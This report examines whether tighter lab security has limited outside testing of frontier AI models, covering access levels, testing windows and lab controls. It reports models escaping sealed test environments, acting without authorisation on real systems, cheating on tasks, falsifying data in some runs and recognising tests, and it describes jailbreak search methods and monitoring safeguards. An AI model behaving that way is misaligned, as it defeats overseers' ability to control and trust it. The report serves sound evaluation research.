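# Has tighter security at frontier AI labs reduced outside scrutiny of their models?

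## What outside testers do and how security could limit them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, usually a large language model. A handful of companies build nearly all of them. Before release, these companies test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also let some external testers examine it. These testers are government institutes, evaluation organisations or researchers outside the company. They bring methods and expertise that the company may lack, and they have less reason than its own staff to want the launch to go ahead.

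Since 2023 the same companies have tightened their security. Each external tester is another outsider with access to a valuable model, so a company could protect the model by showing testers less of it. Whether companies have done this has to be checked separately for each kind of limit. Testers can have too little time, get a different version of the model from the one on sale, or see only the model's answers and not how it produced them. A contract can stop them from publishing, and some researchers never qualify for access.

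### Who the testers are

Governments run some of the best-known testing bodies. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

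Independent organisations do similar work. METR measures how much an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, can accomplish on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free usage. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download, so METR did not need permission to evaluate them.

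Developers also contract specialists, such as biologists and professional hackers, to fill gaps in their own teams. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, treats this as a separate function. These specialists design tests for the company's internal use, while other outsiders re-run the company's tests to see whether the results hold, or try methods of their own. The difference matters when counting "external testing", because a hired specialist may strengthen a company's safety work without being in a position to contradict the company in public.

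Academics mostly work without any agreement. They use the product that everyone else can buy, or they study models whose weights are public.

### One engagement from contract to publication

METR (2026) describes one such test, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The work began with a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then provided the final checkpoint (a version of the model saved at a given point in training) and a second version that METR called "railfree", apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, which passes prompts to a model running on the developer's own machines, so the weights never left OpenAI.

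METR did not state its testing window, the time a tester can use a model before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes windows ranging from no time to more than 20 working days.

OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning traces, the text it writes while working out an answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) shows how such access helped in an earlier test of GPT-5. An automated review of the traces caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the test result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating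 counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, which is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

Outside testers can get some facts only from the company. OpenAI answered a questionnaire for METR and told METR about incidents during internal use of the model. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had assured METR that training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not independently verified them.

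A lab may also review a tester's report before publication. In the GPT-5 engagement, METR sent OpenAI an interim version on August 1, 2025, six days before the public one, and later removed some longer extracts from reasoning traces and details of the company's assurances, as the METR researcher Lucas Sato explained on the forum LessWrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions and found the review reasonable, but it also warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. The contract supports that warning. Outsiders can see that OpenAI had a veto, but they have only the two parties' word on how it was used.

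### What each depth of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary for describing testers' access to a model. With black-box access, a tester writes inputs and studies the outputs. That is enough to try a jailbreak by hand, for instance by rewording a forbidden request until the model complies.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. A tester can use these probabilities to automate the search for a jailbreak. A program changes the prompt slightly, keeps the change if it makes a compliant answer more likely, and repeats. A black-box tester can't measure progress this way, because they see only refusals until a prompt works.

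White-box access lets a tester see and alter the whole model. The tester can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to check whether a model that refuses or fails at a task has a hidden ability that a little training would bring out. A thief with the weights would do much the same, so fine-tuning is a good test of how much harm theft would cause.

Casper and colleagues put information about the model, such as training data, documentation and internal test results, in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. A tester can have plenty of this information but little access to the model itself, or the reverse. Not all authors define the levels of access in the same way. Hurel and colleagues, for example, class fine-tuning as grey-box, so a claim that a tester had "grey-box access" can mean quite different things.

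How much the deeper levels of access add is debatable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a good case for black-box access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues counter that a tester can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and cannot tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. Both points hold. Black-box tests can prove that a model does something dangerous, but they are poor at ruling out that it could.

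### Three kinds of security, and commercial secrecy

Protection against theft keeps model weights and technical secrets from outsiders and disloyal staff. It conflicts most clearly with outside scrutiny when testers are given a copy of the model. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. More limited access can also expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester could use a model's output probabilities to work out parts of its architecture. A cautious developer might therefore let all testers see only the model's answers, without the probabilities.

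But strong theft protection can also make a developer more willing to allow deep tests. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. A company that can offer this safely risks much less by allowing such tests. The tester's own security also matters, because the Frontier Model Forum expects testers to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. Large institutes can presumably do this more easily than a small university group.

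Containment keeps an AI agent from acting outside the systems assigned to it. A developer that fears an escape might forbid testers to connect the agent to the internet or run it with their own tools, which would make the tests less like real use. Testers' own precautions also make tests less realistic. When METR's researchers gave GPT-4 a phishing task in 2023, they intercepted its emails and played the part of the victim. But a well-sealed test environment also lets a developer give outsiders a more dangerous version and let them see what it will try.

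Misuse restriction limits who may use a capable model or what it will do for them. Caps on usage can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Safeguards such as refusal training and filters obstruct testers as much as attackers. If a model refuses a question about pathogens, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered. The remedy is a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. A malicious tester could use such a model to prepare a cyberattack, so a developer that cannot vet testers has good reason to withhold it from everyone. Reliable vetting removes much of that reason.

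Commercial confidentiality, unlike security, means withholding information because competitors could profit from it, whether or not anyone might steal it. In practice the two overlap. Hurel and colleagues list leaks of intellectual property among the security risks and name competitors among the likely thieves. Charnock and colleagues worry that a tester who serves several companies could carry know-how from one to another without any break-in. METR understood OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report as a check for "confidentiality / IP issues". Counting all of these concerns as security would make security appear to explain nearly every limit on outside testing.

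### The claim and its main rival

Hurel and colleagues write in their summary that developers "restrict access out of security concerns" and that testers go without information they need. Later they write more cautiously that perceived security risks "may play a significant role". They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. This is decent evidence that people in the field believe security concerns limit testers' access, but much weaker evidence of how often security measures have hindered testers, which workshops are badly suited to measure.

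The main alternative to the security explanation is that outside testing takes up staff time, can conflict with a launch date, and could expose a company's methods to competitors. Most testing is also voluntary, so a developer can choose to offer less. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that even the White House's framework for testing hacking ability, completed in August 2026, left participation to the companies. Developers have also argued against deep access for reasons unrelated to theft. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code.

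The two explanations overlap. Charnock and colleagues observe that secure access arrangements take up skilled staff, so security can be partly responsible for a shortage of people. A British government paper of September 2025, which Hurel and colleagues cite, blamed a mixture of commercial sensitivity, security and privacy risks, and a lack of established practice. Some limits have neither cause. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report, the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, and then reversed the request.

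Evidence for the security claim would look something like this. A developer locks down its weights, then withdraws fine-tuning access from testers who used to have it, and restores that access once it has built a safer way to provide it. Timing and subject both fit. A shorter testing window fits less well, because the launch calendar explains it more simply. (Hurel and colleagues do rate prolonged query access as a medium risk, since an intruder could extract more over time, so a short window is not proof of a commercial motive.)

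Limits that were in place before security tightened support the rival explanation, that companies restrict testers for reasons other than security. So do cases where one tester, taking the same precautions throughout, gets very different terms from different companies. If access grew while security tightened, that would count against the strong form of the claim that security reduced scrutiny, although testers might have received even more access otherwise. Companies' stated reasons deserve some suspicion, because security is a more acceptable reason to give for limiting access than a launch deadline. Growing model capability also confounds any comparison over time, because it gives developers more to protect and means testers need to look deeper.

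### What the GPT-4 evaluators received in 2023

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. The testers included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI wrote in the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it gave ARC early access to several versions of the model. ARC could not fine-tune them and did not have the final version.

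OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge these abilities in the released model. The preliminary finding was that the early versions were ineffective at replicating on their own.

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested agents on 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to running a targeted phishing attack. The evaluators had no fine-tuning access, so they had to improvise around refusals. When a model wrote that it could not do a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with one promising a plan, and the model continued from there. In one phishing run, the overseer did this ten times, affecting about 6% of the agent's actions. The researchers hoped this would give at least a small hint of what an attacker with fine-tuning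 access could achieve.

After release, ARC ran the launch version through the same tasks, and it completed a few that the early version had not. ARC suggested that OpenAI's later fine-tuning might explain the improvement. But the launch version could also handle much longer texts, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. Either way, the public model was more capable on these tasks than the one ARC had tested before release.

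By June 2026 OpenAI was giving METR a model's final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and the raw reasoning traces, but METR's list of what OpenAI had provided still did not include fine-tuning. Security measures adopted after 2023 cannot explain why ARC lacked the final version and fine-tuning, and OpenAI's description of the engagement gives no reason for either limit. Schedule is a plausible reason for the missing final version. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before release, so outsiders may have had very little time to test it. Schedule does not explain the lack of fine-tuning as easily, and fear of theft or misuse, cost, and the novelty of the arrangement all remain possible reasons.

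## How labs tightened security from 2023 to 2026

Most of the security measures with known dates took effect in May 2025 or later, more than two years after outsiders tested GPT-4. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It has published its security plans and controls, and has said which attackers it does not expect to stop.

### RAND's five levels

Developers and researchers usually describe theft protection on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop:

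- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: the same agencies when they make the theft a top priority.

The scale covers theft of weights only. A company could reach SL4 and still be poor at containing its own agents.

### Who tightened what, and when

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties security to what its models can do, in September 2023. In October 2024 the company described its plans for a stricter tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The plans included clearance levels for staff, research tools that work without direct access to model weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of offices for listening devices. Anthropic wrote that many of these measures were already in place, so the plan does not show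 when each began.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 standard into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed the standard, but could no longer rule that out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a program of more than 100 new controls and reports that 5.2% of the company's employees work in security or related roles. The standard is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not against state programs that target Anthropic specifically.

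Earlier that month Anthropic had also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 covers. These are people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic reasoned that too few employees could steal a model to change the risk much. This leaves ASL-3 somewhat short of RAND's SL3, which should stop insiders too.

Anthropic began a larger effort in April 2026, after concluding that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic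 by default. By early summer most teams had met the targets that let them return to their earlier work.

Anthropic has since moved towards completely cutting some systems off from outside networks. In May 2026 it doubted this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done less work on the corresponding physical security.

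In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI employees could discuss certain secret projects only with colleagues cleared for them. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept sensitive technology on offline systems, checked fingerprints at some doors, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. OpenAI had sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained the model on answers from OpenAI's models. Such copying is partly a commercial concern, and it can be done through ordinary use of the product, without stealing weights.

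OpenAI announced further security measures on August 7, 2026, after disclosing that other models had escaped a sealed test environment. It could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached "Critical", the top threshold for cyberattack ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restrictions on network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption of weights. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. In the same list, it promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra.

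Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and tied it to RAND's security levels in February 2025. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations do not show how well Google protected any particular model.

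Anthropic is also cautious about committing to the higher security levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could help develop novel biological weapons or automate AI research, but Anthropic declines to commit to that standard alone.

### What each measure does to a tester

**Limits on outgoing data** work because model weights are so large, running to terabytes. If the connection out of the secure systems is slow enough, copying the weights takes long enough for the company to notice. A two-terabyte model is more than 300 million times as large as a thousand-word answer, which takes up about six kilobytes, so a tester who only sends prompts will not run into the limit.

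Research on a model's internals can produce as much data as the model's weights. For example, a model with two terabytes of weights might have 100 layers, each of which produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Recording all of them would yield two megabytes per token, so an experiment on a million tokens would produce two terabytes. If the company limited outbound data to protect the weights, the tester would have to run the analysis inside the company's systems and take out only the results.

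Labs can accommodate fine-tuning more easily, because the training examples come in from outside and the altered weights can stay where they are. Documents are small enough to send out under a bandwidth limit, but if a lab blocks outbound traffic by default, someone must approve a route for them.

Direct access to the weights requires **approval by two people**. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's consent. The permission then expires. This process doesn't affect interviews, and it shouldn't affect anyone who queries the model or fine-tunes it through a service the company runs. It does affect testers who want to work on the weights directly. If they have only a few days for testing, even short waits for approval would matter.

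Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects against sophisticated insiders, and this may be a bigger obstacle to that kind of work. The company applies the term to anyone inside who can request even temporary access to systems that process weights. An external tester with the same access would pose the same risk, so a cautious company could refuse to give testers deep access. Stronger controls on insiders would weaken that reason for refusing.

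**Hardware and personnel controls** restrict access to particular machines and people. Anthropic stated in its February 2026 Risk Report that only devices it manages can log in to systems containing weights, that employees' devices run only pre-approved software, and that sensitive operations fail if they come from an unapproved network. People who use the model through the API can still use their own computers, but a tester who wants access to the model's internals probably can't use their own laptop and analysis tools. They would need a company machine and clearance for their software, or would have to ask employees to run the experiment, which would make the test less independent.

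Testers would find it harder still to hold a copy of the model. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have security equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests (simulated attacks by hired experts). If it asked the same of testers, few university groups could comply. Security controls matter little for interviews, apart from background checks and perhaps a rule that sensitive documents stay on the company's premises.

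**Need-to-know lists** most restrict testers who want documents or interviews. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a company cannot isolate its technical methods in a single file, the way it can isolate weights, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Bandwidth limits cannot prevent such leaks, so the company has to control who knows what. Employees may then not know the answer to a tester's question, or may not be allowed to give it. The same lists can restrict testers who want access to the model's internals, because its architecture is often secret. Testers who only query the model need none of this information, though a company may also limit who knows that an unreleased model exists.

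Some of these documents describe the lab's security. Hurel and colleagues include security architecture in the information provided at the deepest level of access. To check a claim about protection against theft, an outsider therefore has to ask for information that would also help a thief.

A company has reason to refuse fine-tuning through its own service to prevent misuse, but little reason to do so to prevent theft. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic filtered the data that customers used for fine-tuning and would consider switching the filter off only for "extremely low risk use cases that involve company personnel". A tester looking for hidden dangerous abilities may need the kind of data that the filter removes.

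The same policy said a model might fail its jailbreak tests if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. It allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a version with weaker safeguards if vetting, monitoring and logs compensated for them. So the policy created a barrier to fine-tuning, but Anthropic could have lifted it for a tester it trusted.

### Rules written for external testers

Anthropic's plans allowed some exceptions for testers from the start. In October 2024 it said it might adjust its safeguards for vetted partners in cases such as safety testing. Anthropic now manually vets users before exempting them from its output filters, and it checks their information security as well as their legitimacy and compliance record, so testers need good security to get this access.

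The clearest exemption is in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. External reviewers of the company's risk reports receive a text redacted only where the law, or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights, requires it. Under a footnote, Anthropic cannot redact material merely because it is sensitive or might leak. The same version requires Anthropic to show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance as before, because some material might be sensitive enough to need tighter control. External reviewers can therefore read passages that many employees cannot.

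For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave METR access to all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For the April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised the redacted text to "some external reviewers".

But Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, asks for a review. Different reviewers may each receive only some sections of the report. The policy gives them answers to some of their questions, but no right to query the model or examine its internals.

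After models under test acted without authorisation on real computer systems, Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models. In August 2026 it began asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the model should run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model's own API. Before the real test, the tester should have the model try to break out under close supervision. During the test, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes beyond its task. Anthropic resumed external tests with these practices in place and says it follows them internally too.

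These rules apply even to testers who use only the API, though protections against theft hardly affect them. Testers that run agents in their own environments must now build and staff the monitoring. They can still ask for internet access, but for unreleased models they must first settle with Anthropic whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that oversteps its limits. OpenAI also said in August that it would recommend security controls to its testing partners for riskier work, but it didn't list the controls.

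Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than external testers usually get, according to its October 2026 roadmap. It set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support such arrangements, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

### How far outsiders have checked the security claims

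Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, and hired attackers regularly test its systems. The company also holds certificates such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These checks provide some assurance, but Anthropic neither named the auditors nor published their findings. Certificates like ISO 27001 show that a company manages security systematically, but they don't show that it could stop a particular thief.

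*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's 186-page report, notes that Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights but redacts the caveats on six of them, without saying which six. In the company's own report, Anthropic concedes that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet keep out the most capable state attackers.

OpenAI's measures for Astra rest on its own announcement, and the account of its 2025 staff restrictions on press reporting.

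Outsiders have tested containment more directly. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, according to ai.rud.is.

In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April, and that the company cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Anthropic says nobody took any weights. The contractors were not safety testers, but the breach gives labs some further reason to check the security of any outside organisation that can query an unreleased model.

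## How long testers get before release

Since late 2024, external testers have typically had about a week or less with a frontier model before its release, judging by figures published by companies and testers. The longest well-documented window in that period was three or four weeks, depending on how one counts. OpenAI said when it began recruiting testers for GPT-4, but not how long any of them had the model.

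### The published figures

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (miclchen), collects the figures on testing time available up to April 2026. Chen used an AI model for the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results. For most entries he quotes the tester's report or the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model at release. His entries for Claude Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card for that model.

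The list also includes two later releases. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the entry for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from Financial Times reporting relayed by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The table's last column converts each window into weekdays, without adjusting for public holidays.

| Model and release | Tester | Published window | Working days |
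|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | About 50 |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
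| o3 and o4-mini, April 16, 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of testing | 15 to 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | Access from September 22 | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 19, 2025 | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from November 13 | 6 to 8 |
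| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on January 24 and 26, length not stated | 8 at most |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | April 2 to 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 at most |
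| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | 0 |

The two oldest entries show long testing periods, but they are also the vaguest. OpenAI wrote that its red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had access to various versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. Chen calculated the 2.5 months from those dates and the launch date. An individual red-teamer may have had access for only a few days of that period.

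The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published companies' own answers about the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. If Google DeepMind's and xAI's answers are right, some of their testers had more time than anyone in the table since GPT-4o. But neither company named its testers, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm this. The answers are also maximums, so other testers may have had much less time. The institute found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba for the models it reviewed.

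### Comparing the windows with 20 business days

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues at one point call this a requirement, which is stronger than the Code's wording. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same number but describes it as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". The Code dates from July 2025, so it can serve only as a comparison for earlier models.

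GPT-5 comes closest to the Code's figure of 20 working days. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. The period from July 10 to August 6 includes 20 working days, so METR's access matched that figure on dates alone.

But METR sent OpenAI its preliminary results on August 1, the 17th working day. It also said the evaluation took three weeks, or about 15 working days. Chen points out that it is unclear whether METR kept its access until release. OpenAI's survey answer gave a maximum of three weeks, which suggests that access ended around August 1 or that OpenAI counted only the time spent testing. METR had 75% of the 20 days if we count the three weeks of evaluation, 85% if we count up to August 1, and 100% if we count up to release.

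The gap is much wider for Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI had three working days, 15% of the Code's 20. Anthropic would have had to hand over a model by January 8 to give a tester all 20 days before the February 5 launch, but Apollo received its first checkpoint 16 days after that date.

Charnock and colleagues warn that if testing starts earlier, a model can change so much during the 20 business days that testers end up assessing something too different from the product. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model and delaying the launch, or by giving testers an early version for most of the window and then the final one to repeat the tests over a shorter period. UK AISI did something like the second with Opus 4.6, testing an early snapshot and later confirming that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

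### Why the figures are hard to compare

Companies often write "days" without saying whether they mean calendar days or working days. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both may have meant the same period. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR had 10 or 11 working days. The eight-day figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is just as unclear. Eight calendar days from November 13 contain six working days, but eight working days would have run up to launch day.

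Having access to a model also doesn't mean spending all of that time testing it. METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet refers to when it did most of the work. It published its report on April 4, 2025, more than a month after the release, so some of the work may have come after launch. METR also had to divide its attention between o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which it had received on August 28. For the last six days, it was testing both models.

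The amount of testing possible in a day also varies, so a week under a tight usage cap could produce less evidence than two days without one. Apollo had GPT-6 Astra for three days, but could run large numbers of tests on only two of them. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they capped their testers' usage, but at higher limits than customers'.

Some testers had a different version of the model from the one released. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days, so it may have had less than eight days with either.

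The release date can be ambiguous too. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. Forkast reports that the US government cleared the model for public rollout that same day and that the public got access on July 9. For a tester who kept access until July 9, treating that date as the release instead of June 26 would add 13 days of pre-release access.

Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, and Chen does not treat the team as independent.

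The biggest problem is that some releases come with no stated testing duration. Chen left out every model for which he found no duration, and he warns that the rest may not be representative. Some newer documents also omit durations, including METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI described work by UK AISI, SecureBio and Irregular, but gave a duration only for Apollo's work.

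Testers have a reason to mention windows that were too short for firm conclusions, and companies have a reason to mention generous ones, so it is hard to tell which way selective reporting skews the table. The published figures do show that several companies have given testers, including experienced ones, very short windows. They are too incomplete to support an average, and any trend in them would mostly reflect which testers happened to publish dates.

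### What a short window costs

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems. They can try basic prompts and run existing tests, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, build the software that lets the model work as an agent, or repeat failed runs. METR had more time than most with o3, and still wrote that it had done the work "over only three weeks".

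Testers can do a lot in a few days if their tests are ready beforehand. In its week with Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI ran hundreds of hacking challenges and had the model help human specialists with real tasks. The work uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source software.

UK AISI used its three days to run tests that it could compare with results from two earlier Claude models. It found no attempts by Opus 4.6 to sabotage AI safety research, and the model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI said it had tried a limited number of sabotage scenarios and had not tested other ways the model could cause harm. It did not attribute these limits to the three-day period, though more time would presumably have allowed more scenarios.

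Rehiring testers helps for the same reason. OpenAI wrote that the private companies attacking Astra's safeguards had worked on several earlier launches and had become familiar with its policies and systems. New testers would have to spend part of a short testing period learning them.

Rare behavior is harder to catch in a short test, because testers need many runs to see it even once. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had done only 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. It could do 10,000 runs in so little time because OpenAI let it run many at once.

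A developer can make up for some lost testing days by raising usage limits. Higher limits help testers run tests faster, but they help much less with inventing tests, because people have to think of a scenario, build it, read what the model did, and fix whatever made the scenario unconvincing.

Testers who get no time with a model before release can still examine it afterward. Ticong notes that a later UK AISI review of Mythos 5.1 could find problems, but too late to change the safeguards before launch.

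### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo's attempt to test Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest published case of a tester giving up partly for lack of time. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another two days later, then launched the model on February 5. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the launch.

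In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment (flagrant pursuit of goals that Anthropic had not intended). But the model often stated that it might be in a test. This undermines the result, because detecting a possible test may be enough to make a model behave well.

Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In an account they wrote together, Apollo and Anthropic tell readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic added that it was still interested in working with Apollo and others on the problem.

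*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the failure to the model's awareness of being tested, and objects that Anthropic treated it as a procedural footnote. The joint statement also cites time. The model's awareness created a need for new experiments, and Apollo stopped because of how long they would take. The same testing window might have been enough for a model that did not recognise tests.

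A longer window may not have solved the problem. Apollo did not estimate how many weeks it needed, and it is unclear from the statement whether it asked for more time. Better tests may also be very hard to build. But in UK AISI's simulations, the same model, Opus 4.6, mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, so how often it does this depends heavily on the test. A tester with more time could try to build scenarios where it happens less.

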